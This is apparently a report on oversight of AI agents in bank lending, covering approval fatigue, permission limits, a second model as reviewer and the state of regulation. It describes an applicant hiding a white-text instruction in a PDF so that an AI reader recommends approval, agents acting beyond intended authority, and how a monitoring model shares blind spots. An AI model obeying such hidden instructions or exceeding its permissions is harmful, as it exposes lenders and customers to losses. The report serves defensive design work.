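Links to sources are very good for catching invented or miscopied figures. They are much less useful for catching omissions, because they lead only to the pages the agent used. To find the grant, a reviewer has to read the accounts.

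Checking all 40 claims at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, and software can match most figures to their sources. The reviewer's time is better spent on the notes to the accounts and the few figures that determine whether the loan meets the lender's policy. The lender can also record which pages each reviewer opened, to identify anyone who looked only at the linked pages.

### Where approval becomes routine

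If the agent asks for approval at 12 points in each application, a reviewer with 40 applications gets 480 requests a day, or one a minute for eight hours. Most will be trivial, such as permission to open a bank statement. By the afternoon, the reviewer may approve an offer to the customer as quickly as everything else. If the agent asked for approval only at the two most important steps, the reviewer would have six minutes for each request.

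For the other steps, the lender can rely on monitoring. Morrison Foerster explains that the OCC distinguishes between "human-in-the-loop" controls, in which a person approves an action before it happens, and "human-on-the-loop" controls, in which a person watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The practical ability is harder to provide than the authority. If an agent pays out a loan two seconds after finishing the memo, an employee watching a dashboard can't stop the payment. Holding each payment for an hour would give the employee a chance to do so.

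A record that someone approved a text doesn't show how carefully they reviewed it. The OCC prepared its framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. This shows that a person took responsibility, but not how many mistakes they found. Similarly, Ruppert lists six types of agents at brokerage firms, including agents for fraud detection and trade execution, and mentions "varying levels of human oversight", but doesn't report how often people reject what the agents propose.

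### Limits on an agent's actions

The strictest controls belong on actions that are hard to undo. For the printing company's loan, a sensible arrangement might be:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read the applicant's file | No approval needed, but no access to other customers' files |
| Request a credit report | No approval needed, but only one request per application |
| Ask the applicant for a missing document | Standard wording; staff check a sample |
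| Change a figure in the loan system | Reviewer approves after seeing the document |
| Send an offer or refusal | Reviewer decides after reading the file |
| Pay out the loan or change the payee's bank details | Agent has no access; two people must approve |
| Change its own permissions or delete logs | Agent has no access |

Ruppert warns that agents may act beyond the authority their users intended. A lender should therefore build hard limits into its payment and loan systems rather than just write them into the agent's instructions, which the model may misinterpret or fail to follow. If the lender lets an agent make small payments, such as fee refunds, it needs a daily total as well as a cap on each payment. With a £100 cap and no daily total, an agent stuck in a loop could pay out £500,000 in 5,000 refunds overnight.

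Applicants can also try to manipulate an agent, for example by hiding an instruction in white text in a PDF so that any AI system reading it recommends approval. If the agent can only read and draft, the worst result is a bad memo, which a reviewer may catch, but if it can also change records and send money, the lender could lose £200,000 before anyone looks. The OCC's framework therefore suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, the ways an attacker could get in or do damage.

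The second approver of a payment should work from the original documents rather than the agent's summary.

### A second model as reviewer

A lender could have a second language model check the first one's memos. The second model can compare all 40 claims in every memo with their sources, whereas a human reviewer would take far too long and get tired. But both models could make the same mistakes.

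Suppose 60 of 1,000 memos contain a serious error. The second model normally catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound memos. People then read every flagged memo and correct any errors they find. The table shows the results if the second model also has a blind spot that covers half of the first model's errors.

| | No shared blind spot | Half the errors in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
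| Errors caught | 48 | 24 |
| Sound memos flagged | 47 | 47 |
| Memos people must read | 95 | 71 |
| Errors remaining | 12 | 36 |

The shared blind spot leaves the lender with three times as many errors but fewer flags, so the first model might seem to be doing better. Planted errors may not reveal the problem, because the people who choose them may not think of the mistakes that both models miss. The lender would learn more by having people read a random sample of the memos that the second model passed. In a sample of 200, they should find about three errors if the models have no shared blind spot and about eight if they do.

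Using a different supplier may help, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text. Giving the second model a different task is probably more useful. If it only checks figures against their sources, it will pass the printing company's £90,000, but if it lists any one-off income in the accounts without seeing the memo, it might find the grant. Different evidence also helps. A forged bank statement could fool every model that reads it, but accounts taken directly from a public register might expose the forgery.

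Even with the blind spot, the second model removes 24 of the 60 errors, and people have to read only 71 memos plus the sample. It is a good way to choose what people read, but a poor substitute for the person who approves a large payment, because mistakes that both models make would go undetected. If the applicant is an individual, a decision that only models have checked still counts as solely automated under data protection law. The second model is also opaque, so its approval doesn't explain the first one's recommendation.

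### Where the rules stand

US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, their model risk guidance, because they consider these models novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for them. The exclusion makes some sense because SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and a credit memo written by a language model is not a quantitative estimate. But if a language model reads payslips and passes the income to a boosted credit model, the guidance covers the credit model, and the agencies count the quality of its inputs as part of its risk. The bank therefore has good reason to test the language model too.

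In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had not done so by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026). Such a request would only open a comment period. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that bankers are left to sort out many concerns about agents for themselves.

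The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a prudent bank will probably still read the framework, because the bank's examiners may use it.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that AI had become a topic in routine bank examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October, US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

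US states have been more active than the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state authorities supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State attorneys general also want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving AI agents out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

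FINRA has not written separate rules for AI agents. Ruppert says its existing rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply. But FINRA wants brokerage firms to tighten their AI controls in 2027, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has reminded firms and their senior managers that they keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents. This gives managers a strong personal reason to want hard limits on payments. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board has published 12 "sound practices" for firms to consider when they adopt AI, according to Hodge's *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (2026).

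Singapore offers the most practical help. Before the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines in October, Fintech News Singapore reported that they would cover agents. Firms can also use the Project MindForge toolkit, which MAS announced on 20 March 2026. A consortium of 24 financial firms and other partners developed it, according to TechNode Global. The toolkit's handbook has four parts, on oversight, risk management, controls over the AI life cycle, and the skills and infrastructure firms need, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). A supplement describes financial institutions' experiences. On 24 March, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes.

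Another Singaporean framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), covers how a firm authorises agents' actions, when a person has to step in, and what the firm records about consequential decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore. For the printing company's loan, a lender would have to decide in advance who can release the £200,000 and what evidence that person must see first. MAS has not committed to making SAFR mandatory.
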